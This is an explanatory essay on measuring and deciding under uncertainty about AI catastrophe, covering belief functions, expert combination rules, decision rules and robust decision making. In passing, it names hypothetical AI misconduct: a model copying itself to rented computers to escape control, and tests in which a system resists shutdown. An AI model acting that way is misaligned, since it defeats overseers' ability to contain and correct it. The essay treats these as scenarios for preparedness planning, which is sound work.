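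In the same footnote, Lohn says that for a Bayesian, ignorance means starting from a probability of 0.5. One simple way to apply this is to split the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe. This turns [0.2, 0, 0.8] into a more sensible 60 per cent, but it turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into about 50 per cent, where Lohn has 25. It also raises the sceptics' probability in the table to about 25 per cent and the concerned group's to about 50. Their estimates then differ by a factor of two instead of 250, although nobody has changed their mind about the evidence.

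Lohn could answer that this supports him, because it shows there is no neutral way to turn ignorance into a probability. But he also suggests that analysts could work out a triplet from an expert's stated probability and one extra question, such as what fraction of the necessary information the expert has. That works only if the expert used Lohn's formula to reach the probability, and few would have. Asking experts directly how strong the evidence is on each side is safer.

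### Combining two experts

A government will usually consult more than one expert. Lohn considers two experts, one 15 per cent confident of catastrophe and the other 20 per cent, and shows that the combined figure depends on what the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent.

Suppose first that they mean ignorance, so the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The experts are then like two unreliable witnesses who accuse the same man. The case against him collapses only if both are unreliable:

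0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

The combined Belief in catastrophe is the remaining 0.32. Neither expert has any evidence against it, so its Plausibility is 1.

Now suppose that each expert is certain of no catastrophe to the extent that they aren't certain of one. The triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and an analyst combines them like this:

1. Both experts point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
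2. Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
3. They contradict each other: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29.

The methods handle the 0.29 of conflict differently. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. There is no ignorance left, so Plausibility is also 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

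Lohn also tries an intermediate approach, in which an analyst treats each expert as only 30 per cent reliable and assigns the remaining 70 per cent to ignorance. The triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| What the rest of each expert's confidence means | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
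| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliable) | Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliable) | Yager's rule | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliable) | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Belief in catastrophe varies more than tenfold in this table, although the experts said "15 per cent" and "20 per cent" every time.

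The last row uses logarithmic pooling, a kind of average for experts who have looked at the same evidence. Dempster's and Yager's rules instead assume that each expert brings independent evidence. If 20 experts each have a Belief of 0.15 and assign the remaining 0.85 to ignorance, either rule gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 0.96. That would be right if each expert had found a separate reason for alarm, but far too high if all 20 had read the same article. Pooling usually suits AI experts better because they mostly study the same systems and read one another's papers.

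The 0.042 from Dempster's rule is lower than either expert's figure because the calculation treats anything below 50 per cent as evidence against catastrophe. But suppose both experts started from a probability of 1 per cent, and separate pieces of evidence raised one to 15 per cent and the other to 20 per cent. Both have then found evidence for catastrophe, and combining it by ordinary probability theory gives about 81 per cent. An analyst who doesn't know where the experts started can't tell whether their answers should raise or lower the combined figure.

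### Two doctors and a brain tumour

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Lohn cites Zadeh's 1986 paper, *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, for the warning that combining evidence can have paradoxical results. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*, a software tutorial, works through his case. One doctor gives a patient a 99 per cent chance of meningitis and a 1 per cent chance of a brain tumour, while another gives a 99 per cent chance of concussion and a 1 per cent chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards the others and makes the tumour certain.

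Something similar could happen with AI. If one expert is almost sure that AI will make everyone rich, another is almost sure that it will soon stop improving, and both give an AI-assisted war a 1 per cent chance, the rule would imply that war is certain.

Yager's rule avoids this by treating 0.9999 of the total as ignorance, which fairly summarises two doctors who contradict each other. Dempster's rule also gives sensible answers once the doctors admit that they might be wrong. If each is 90 per cent reliable and the remaining 10 per cent is treated as ignorance, the tumour falls back to about 1 per cent, while meningitis and concussion get about 47 per cent each. Zadeh's example is therefore mainly a warning against recording experts as having no ignorance. Lohn gives the same warning when he discusses how to read a single probability.

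### What Belief measures

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, raised a deeper objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argued that Belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. A technician repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a part is to be faulty, but the Belief that it is faulty is the probability that the evidence rules out every other explanation. If she used Belief to decide which parts to replace, she might leave in place one that is very probably broken.

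He illustrates the difference with an example. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will toss a coin to guess which. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50 per cent, whichever sandwich it is. But his Belief that he will win is zero, because without knowing the sandwich, neither heads nor tails would prove that he has won. If Mary tells him which sandwich she made, one side of the coin would prove it, so his Belief rises to 0.5 whether she says ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief alone might therefore pay to hear her answer, although it can't improve his chances.

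Lohn has a partial defence, because he wants people to report Plausibility too. Paul's Plausibility of winning falls from 1 to 0.5 when he learns about the sandwich, so a reader who sees both numbers can tell that he has become better informed rather than more likely to win.

That defence doesn't work for Pearl's other example. A court has found one of three prisoners guilty, and each is equally likely to be the one. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The chance that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. Dempster's rule gives exactly 50 per cent for both Belief and Plausibility, which implies that no ignorance remains. It would have given the same answer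 if the jailer had named the third prisoner, so the first could have raised his estimate of his own chance of guilt from 33 to 50 per cent without asking the jailer.

Pearl also found that the theory handles "if" statements badly. Suppose a bus is late with 90 per cent certainty if there is frost and with 70 per cent certainty if there isn't. Someone who doesn't know whether there is frost should be at least 70 per cent confident that the bus will be late. The usual way of encoding such rules in Dempster-Shafer theory gives a Belief of only 0.63, which is 0.9 × 0.7. This is a serious drawback for assessing AI danger, because most arguments about catastrophe are made of "if" statements. For example, each of Carlsmith's steps is conditional on the earlier ones having happened. Pearl noted that the theory can reproduce an ordinary probability model if somebody supplies every number, but its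 main attraction is that people can leave numbers out.

Lohn acknowledges that Pearl is a critic but quotes him as saying that Belief and Plausibility offer a "rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Pearl adds in the next sentence of his abstract that the available methods for basing decisions on this evidence can't use that richness, and that simpler methods compete with them. So his praise supports using Belief and Plausibility to describe evidence, but not using the combination rules to decide what to do.

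### How much of the proposal survives

Different rules can lead to "strange and varied outcomes", which Lohn calls an important shortcoming, and he says that no rule is always best. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be just as sceptical of them. Experts may be worse at estimating them because they have had more practice with probabilities, or better if a source's reliability is easier to judge than its claims. Lohn mainly wants clearer communication, and he doesn't claim that the new figures would be more accurate.

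But the familiar words may also mislead. Someone who hasn't read the definition would take a Plausibility of 0.997 to mean near-certainty, when it means only that there is hardly any evidence against the claim. The claim that AI will cure every disease by 2100 might have a similar Plausibility. Lohn expects that high ignorance could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so motivate stronger action. But a minister who acted on Plausibility alone would have to take every speculative claim seriously until there was evidence against it.

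Lohn adds that the researchers behind the forecasting tournament and the 22-person study now want people to give more weight to alternative frameworks, including his. He cites a 2025 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis* by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and others, on the limits of bringing opponents together to debate AI risk. Even in Lohn's account, the researchers want to add methods rather than give up forecasting. Karger similarly told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that he didn't think forecasting was the only approach people should use.

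Lohn's two extra questions don't depend on the disputed mathematics. An official can ask what evidence there is for and against a catastrophe, and how much the expert doesn't know, without combining the answers in a formula.

### Ranges and the climate panel's two scales

A more familiar alternative is a range of probabilities, such as 1 to 30 per cent. People who work with imprecise probabilities already use such ranges, which follow the ordinary rules of probability. A range resembles the gap between Belief and Plausibility, but Lohn warns against always treating those two as the lower and upper limits of a probability, because that interpretation can fail when the judgments of experts who disagree are combined.

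Anyone who reports a range also has to say what it covers. "1 to 30 per cent" might mean that one person can't settle on a figure within that range, that the experts in a group gave answers from 1 to 30, or that 90 per cent of them did. A reader who confuses these could think that the experts share the same uncertainty when each is confident and they disagree with one another. If the range included every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out, it could be as wide as 0.1 to 99.7 per cent, as for the expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Reporting that range would be honest but would hardly help anyone choose a policy.

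The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, separates the probability of a claim from the quality of the evidence. Its likelihood scale gives words a numerical meaning:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
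| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates confidence on a five-level scale, from very low to very high. The panel's authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. They can also state their confidence in a finding without giving a likelihood, which suits cases where the evidence is too thin for a probability.

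Lohn's triplet contains much the same information. His formula for Belief multiplies the probability by the share that isn't ignorance, so [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is another way of writing "25 per cent, but I know almost nothing". The panel expresses the second part in words and doesn't require anyone to estimate what fraction of the relevant facts they have, which is hard when some of those facts are unknown unknowns.

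The likelihood scale would need more steps at the bottom before anyone used it for extinction from AI. The tournament medians of 0.38 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for AI experts both count as "very unlikely", and so does the public's 1 in 30 million. Nearly everyone at the tournament could accept "very unlikely, with low confidence", but that wording would hide what they disagreed about.

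### How readers understand stated uncertainty

Readers don't reliably interpret the panel's words as it intends. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probability they thought sentences from the panel's reports expressed. Their answers tended to be closer to 50 per cent than the official definitions, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Printing the numerical range next to the word brought the answers closer to the definitions.

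Most people have a rough idea of what "very likely" means, yet many still misread it, so they may well misread the technical meanings of "Belief" and "Plausibility" too. If Lohn's terms reach the public, they should probably come with a short explanation every time, such as "we found little evidence for this and almost none against it".

Officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), reports five experiments on this question, including one on the BBC News website. Readers saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced their trust in the figures and their source only slightly, while a vague verbal warning, for example that the true number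 could be somewhat higher or lower, reduced it more.

These experiments suggest that experts can state a range without losing much credibility. But the experiments used figures that official statisticians had estimated from data. Readers might react differently to a p(doom) of 1 to 30 per cent, which is not based on such data and is far wider than a typical range for unemployment.

Vague language can also discard information that forecasters have, as when an analyst changes a superforecaster's 23 per cent to "unlikely". In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into broad categories, like those that intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

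That result applies to questions whose answers people soon learned. Nobody knows whether the difference between a 3 per cent and a 4 per cent estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is meaningful. For short-range questions about AI, such as whether a model will pass a certain test next year, the experiment is a good reason to keep exact numbers. For extinction, the better reason is that exact numbers show how much people's estimates differ, even if nobody can justify the last digit.

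### Talking to people who distrust the numbers

Even a carefully explained probability can stall a discussion. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) thinks this often happens because people follow different conventions without noticing. Some report the probability that their own model of the world implies, while others first adjust for the possibility that the model has gaps they can't see. If someone using the first convention puts the chance of doom at 90 per cent, a listener using the second hears a claim to have foreseen nearly everything that might make the prediction wrong. The listener objects that nobody can predict the future that well, and they never discuss the reasons for the estimate. Ngo writes that his debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, kept stalling in this way.

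To show how a model can have such gaps, he imagines someone 200 years ago who wonders whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. This person could consider every science they knew or could imagine, and would still miss computer science.

Ngo gives three pieces of advice to people who want to discuss AI risk with outsiders:

- Describe your model instead of making a claim about the world. "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" invites questions about the paths, while "we're all going to die" invites disbelief.
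- If you do make a claim about the world, word it so that it would still be true if you allowed for more unknowns. "We're probably all going to die" is safer than leaving out "probably".
- If you give a number, say that it comes from your own model and would change if you allowed for what the model might be missing.

Ngo also suggests that the best way to state a probability to such an audience is something like "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", which is close to the triplet that Lohn proposed three years later. In practice, he says, people tend to add the Knightian share to "false", because they think the other side has the burden of proof. This can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, but she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is no guide at all. Her triplet is [0.45, 0.05, 0.5]. She could report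 90 per cent by ignoring the unknown half, 70 per cent by dividing it equally, or 45 per cent by counting it all as "no catastrophe".

Some of Ngo's readers doubted that wording was the main problem. One thought many critics of Yudkowsky reject his whole way of reasoning about AI and would object just as much to a gentler phrase. Ngo agreed that there are deep philosophical disagreements, but thought they might matter less once people discussed AI in detail.

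Another reader disputed that allowing for unknowns should make people less worried. He found it hard to predict when and how anyone would build very capable AI, and this made him more pessimistic, because it is difficult to make something safe if nobody can foresee how it will behave. A third reader agreed that doubting one's own model lowers p(doom) only if one has other grounds for optimism, such as expecting new technologies to turn out well. Such doubt wouldn't reassure someone who expects a more intelligent species to displace a less intelligent one.

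One reader suggested that people say what would show that their model is wrong. For example, a forecaster might give a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, assuming that AI can do AI research cheaply and that companies keep taking the same risks as now. A listener who thinks 90 per cent absurd can still ask how the forecast would change if AI research stayed expensive, and both can watch whether the research stays expensive. Ngo replied that this doesn't cover the hardest cases, in which a concept the whole forecast relies on turns out to be the wrong way to think about the subject.

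## How should one decide when the probabilities are unknown?

A minister who is told that the chance of catastrophe is "1 to 30 per cent, with low confidence" still has to approve or refuse an AI system. Whether that estimate is precise enough to decide on depends on what society stands to gain and lose.

Suppose a government can let a company go ahead with a powerful new AI system or make it wait several years. If the system is harmless, going ahead is worth +10 (all figures here are imaginary) and delay is worth +7, because people have to wait for the benefits. If the system is dangerous, going ahead causes a catastrophe, valued at −1,000, while delay is valued at −100, because engineers use the time to remove most of the danger but not all of it.

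| Choice | System harmless | System dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +10 | −1,000 |
| Delay | +7 | −100 |

If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected values are:

Go ahead: 10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p

Delay: 7(1 − p) − 100p = 7 − 107p

They are equal when 903p = 3, so p is about 0.33 per cent, or 1 in 301. The government does better to go ahead below that probability and to delay above it.

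Now suppose that advisers can say only that p lies between 0.1 and 20 per cent. Going ahead is worth 9.0 and delay 6.9 if p is 0.1 per cent, but going ahead is worth −192 and delay −14 if p is 20 per cent, so the better option depends on where p falls in the range. If the advisers find good reasons to raise the lower end to 1 per cent, delay is better at every probability in the range, even though the top is still 20 times the bottom.

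A rough estimate is enough when its whole range lies on one side of the threshold. In this example, the decision is the same whether the danger is 5 or 15 per cent, but evidence that it is below 0.2 per cent would reverse the decision.

The threshold depends on values. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might put the two bad outcomes at −1,000,000 and −100,000 instead, and the threshold would fall to about 1 in 300,000. Two ministers with the same credence could then disagree about what to do, and better forecasts would not help them agree.

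### Rules that need no probabilities

Some decision rules use only the payoffs. One is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of going ahead is −1,000 and the worst outcome of delay is −100, so the maximin choice is delay.

Minimax regret compares each result with the best that the government could have achieved in the same circumstances. If the system is harmless, a government that delayed gets 7 when it could have had 10, so its regret is 3. If the system is dangerous, a government that went ahead gets −1,000 when it could have had −100, so its regret is 900. Under this rule, the government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again delay.

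The rules differ in how they treat benefits. If a harmless system brought +2,000 instead of +10, a government that delayed might regret losing 1,993, and minimax regret would favour going ahead. Maximin would still favour delay, because it considers only the worst outcomes. Ellsberg's subjects took a less extreme approach than maximin, giving the worst case extra weight when they distrusted their information but still considering other outcomes.

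### When delay can also end in catastrophe

Both rules favour delay here because only going ahead can lead to −1,000. But a less careful rival might build a dangerous system while the company waits. Delay would then give −1,000, and going ahead would give −100 because the more careful company would stay in the lead and limit the damage.

| Choice | System harmless | System dangerous | Careless rival | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
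|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +10 | −1,000 | −100 | −1,000 | 900 |
| Delay | +7 | −100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 900 |

Maximin and minimax regret now both give a tie. If the rival's catastrophe were slightly worse, at −1,001, both rules would favour going ahead, and at −999 both would favour delay. This would hold even if the rival were a million times less likely than the company to cause a catastrophe. A government that ignores probabilities entirely therefore bases its decision on tiny differences between made-up numbers.

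Expected value can break the tie, but it needs a probability for the careless rival as well. If that probability is 5 per cent, delay is better only when the chance that the company's own system is dangerous exceeds about 5.3 per cent. The range of 1 to 20 per cent was enough to settle the simpler choice, but it can't settle this one because it includes values on both sides of that threshold.

The most serious objection to the precautionary principle, which calls for preventing serious harm before the science is settled, has the same structure. If every option might cause serious harm, a strict version of the principle forbids all of them, including doing nothing. Sunstein has made this objection for many years, and thinks people get an answer from the principle only by focusing on some dangers and overlooking others.

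Precaution also has less dramatic drawbacks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These losses are easy to neglect because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The report adds that the argument from catastrophe, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

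Defenders reply that the principle was never meant for every choice. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version, with conditions adapted from John Rawls. It applies maximin only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. The outcomes must also be realistic, so nobody can block a precaution just by imagining a disaster it might cause.

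The first version of the example could meet those conditions, if people don't much mind getting 7 instead of 10 and can live with −100. Once the table includes the careless rival, delay no longer guarantees an acceptable result, and the narrower principle offers no guidance. A defender can say that this is better than bad guidance. But whether the principle applies then depends on whether the rival is a realistic danger, which is a rough judgement of probability even if it doesn't require a number.

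### Is radical uncertainty a reason to carry on?

Some people think that uncertainty itself favours going ahead with AI. The economist Tyler Cowen argued this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He wrote that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press when it was introduced, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He suspected that long arguments about the future make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it would hold together. He concluded that society should "take the plunge", though he supported alignment research and had funded some of it.

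Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander wasn't sure what Cowen's argument was, so he tested three versions of it on another uncertain event, the approach of a hundred-mile-long alien starship.

- **New things rarely kill everyone.** No alien starship has arrived before, so there is no record to consult. With AI, people can choose their record. Roughly a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have left humanity alive, which suggests a danger near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced its human-like predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a danger near 100 per cent.
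- **Extinction is only one of many possibilities.** If someone lists 100 things the aliens might do and only one is to kill everybody, the danger seems to be 1 per cent. Anyone can halve it by thinking of another hundred harmless things for them to do.
- **Nobody has proved that there is a danger.** Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people took the absence of studies showing that the virus spread between humans as a reason to relax, and it did spread between humans.

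Alexander put his credence in extinction from AI at 33 per cent and complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean almost anything. He is right that ignorance doesn't make a danger small. But Cowen also had a reply to people who ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He thought nobody could choose to stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway. He also thought AI would at least bring benefits and might help with other threats to humanity. If America waited, he expected China to take the lead, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. This is the case of the careless rival in the table, and Alexander doesn't answer it in his post.

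Cowen's reply has its own weakness, because it consists of forecasts. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, it is hard to see how he can know that a Chinese lead would be worse or that countries won't cooperate when the danger becomes clearer. The possibility of a careless rival shows that uncertainty doesn't automatically favour delay, but it doesn't show that uncertainty favours going ahead.

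A country may also lose little by coming second in the AI race. Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that a runner-up who handles AI accidents better can overtake the winner. If AI brings the winner benefits of 100 a year and damage of 90, the winner gains 10 a year. A country that starts five years later but suffers 5 per cent less damage gains 14.5 a year, and its total gain passes the winner's about 16 years after the winner started. This weakens the argument that a country must win the race to prosper. It is less reassuring to someone who fears that a rival's system will kill people everywhere, because Jackson's four scenarios stop short of extinction, and in the worse ones the damage from AI spreads across borders.

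The opposite error is to treat uncertainty as proof of danger. Someone who says "we don't understand these systems, so they will probably kill us" is also basing a forecast on ignorance. So is someone who plans as if a catastrophe were certain because nobody can rule it out. Alexander's 50 per cent rule for total ignorance can lead to this mistake if people apply it to extinction.

Uncertainty can still be a good reason for caution when the possible losses are much larger than the gains. Suppose a minister thinks the chance that the system is dangerous is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5 per cent. Her overall probability is 2.55 per cent, well above the 0.33 per cent threshold in the original example. She should delay even though the system is probably safe, because she would lose 900 by going ahead with a dangerous system and only 3 by delaying a safe one. If she had a careless rival, she would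 also have to weigh the danger of waiting in the same way.

### How small a chance deserves investigation?

It takes much less evidence to justify looking into a danger than to justify stopping a technology. The general rule, according to Price (2023) in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, wrote the piece after a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on the harms AI was already causing.

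Price borrows an argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas about the consequences of error. An emergency room admits many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending one heart attack patient home could be fatal. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price likewise thinks that those who want to set aside the danger of extinction bear the burden of proof, and that they should ask how likely they are to be mistaken and whether they are certain enough, given how serious the mistake would be.

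The payoff example shows that a study can be worthwhile even when danger is very unlikely. Suppose that a study costs 0.01, a thousandth of the benefit of a harmless system, and would certainly reveal whether the system is dangerous. If the government would otherwise go ahead, finding the danger saves 900, so the study is worth its cost whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 90,000. A study that would find the danger only one time in ten is worthwhile if the chance is above 1 in 9,000. Delay without a study was justified only if the chance was above 1 in 301.

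Price is less clear about the difference between a danger that deserves attention and one that is too large to accept. He looks for a safety standard but rejects the space shuttle as a model. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100 per launch. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. The limit requires very little when it serves only as a reason to pay for research. Using it to approve systems would forbid nearly all of them, because regulators can count accidents over millions of flights but nobody could show that a new AI system meets such a standard.

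A common objection is that tiny probabilities would then determine every decision. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises a man an enormous reward for his wallet. However little the man believes him, the mugger can name a reward so large that its expected value exceeds the money in the wallet. Similarly, anyone could stop any project by claiming that it has a tiny chance of destroying the world.

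Price accepts that this is a reasonable point, but answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of those who raise a concern, which rules out the mugger. He also thinks the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities that people claim for disaster are "very far from tiny". The tournament medians support him, since even the superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't be convinced, because they consider such figures unreliable, but even if they are, it doesn't follow that the true probability is tiny.

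### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making, RAND's method of looking for policies that do acceptably across many futures, doesn't require people to agree on probabilities first. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes using computers to stress-test policies against many possible futures instead of trying to predict which one will happen. His example is a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies for reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

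The payoff example is small enough to work through by hand.

1. **List the policies.** The government starts with two, going ahead and delay. It also says what would count as failure. Suppose it will not accept an expected value below −100.

2. **Generate many futures.** An analyst varies whatever is uncertain. Here that is the chance that the company's system is dangerous and the chance of a careless rival, and each can be 0.1, 1, 5 or 20 per cent. That gives 16 combinations. A real study would vary many more quantities and use a simulation to work out what each policy leads to.

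3. **Find where each policy fails.** The table shows which policy falls below −100 in each future.

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Rival 0.1% | Rival 1% | Rival 5% | Rival 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Neither | Neither | Neither | Delay |
| 1% | Neither | Neither | Neither | Delay |
| 5% | Neither | Neither | Neither | Delay |
| 20% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead | Both |

4. **Revise the policies.** Going ahead fails when the system is very likely to be dangerous, and delay fails when a careless rival is very likely. This suggests a policy that guards against both. The company might release the system to a few closely monitored users, and share its safety methods with rivals. Suppose that this guarded release gives +8 if the system is harmless, −300 if it is dangerous and −150 if there is a careless rival. Its expected value stays above −100 in all 16 futures, and its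 lowest value is about −85.

5. **Set signposts for change.** A signpost is an observable event that tells the government to reconsider. The guarded release would itself fail if the chance of danger rose above 25 to 35 per cent, depending on the rival. Tests in which the system resisted shutdown might be a signpost for switching to delay. So might an agreement that let inspectors into the rival's laboratories, since waiting would then be safer.

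People who disagree about the probabilities could all accept the guarded release. Maximin and minimax regret could not settle the choice between the original options, but both favour this one. However, if each danger really has a probability of only 0.1 per cent, the guarded release is worth 7.5, less than the 8.9 from going ahead. This approach also depends on somebody thinking of a better policy, and no method guarantees that one exists.

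Signposts are hard to use because people dispute what a milestone means once it is reached, and because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI systems can finish software projects that take several weeks, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying automatic responses to such events. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and made tests obsolete that were meant to last for years, and none of those events alone changed policy dramatically.

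### Has anyone used it for AI?

Work on applying robust decision making to AI still consists mostly of proposals, with one small pilot in 2026. The full method requires simulating a policy across thousands of possible futures, and no published study appears to have done this for an AI policy.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include too little about what different organizations would do if prevention failed. He proposes that a public authority keep a registry of scenarios. For each scenario, AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

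The registry wouldn't require them to agree on probabilities. Mengesha thinks this matters because of experiments with climate change games, in which players must together pay enough to avoid a disaster. When players don't know how much is enough, they stop cooperating, even if they would all prefer to cooperate. Seeing one another's plans could reduce some of that uncertainty, but nobody has tried the registry.

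*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, which was meant to identify what a government should be able to do in any AI crisis. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, for instance, somebody would have to detect it, and some agency would need the legal power to shut it down. Planners can ask who would do each without knowing how likely the event is.

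Ranking dangers by probability can leave such events out. According to the paper, Britain's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years ahead or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations for it didn't allow for the way people without symptoms spread COVID-19.

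The team wrote 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each subject, they chose contrasting features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios that combined them differently. They also listed 65 abilities a government might need. For each scenario, they planned to ask whether an ability would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others.

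They then compared several decision rules. One favours abilities that help without backfiring, another counts only abilities that would decisively change the course of the crisis, and a third considers only existential scenarios. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the rule that requires decisive effects, which mobilizing institutions satisfied in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing an AI system already in use.

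If that result held up, a government could begin improving coordination before settling the probabilities or its attitude to risk. But the team did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 abilities, at most twice each. They didn't simulate any futures, and they say they hold the ranking "lightly". The pilot shows that a small group can carry out the procedure, but it is not good evidence about which abilities governments should fund.

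Other recent work at RAND shares the aim but not the full method. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that would be useful whether very capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and better tests of AI systems. Frelinger and Mueller argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, and keep its later options open. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues report in *Infinite Potential* (2026) on ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic from an AI-designed virus. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, but they explore one scenario in depth, and a policy that works in it may fail in others.

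### Who chooses the futures?

Critics object that robust decision making brings probabilities back in through the choice of futures. In the worked example, going ahead and delay each failed in 4 of the 16 futures, so they looked equally risky. If the analyst adds two more values, 22 and 24 per cent, for the chance that the system is dangerous, going ahead fails in 12 of the resulting 24 futures and delay in 6. Going ahead now looks twice as risky, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If the analyst instead leaves out the futures in which a careless rival is very likely, which has the same effect as giving them a probability of zero, delay never fails.

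Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by American emergency planners were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks. Their own scenarios fit a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress, and when several scenarios had the same combination of features, they preferred the more severe one. They concede that giving every scenario the same weight isn't neutral, because the mix of scenarios then determines how much each kind counts. Adding explicit weights would require them to make the predictions they wanted to avoid.

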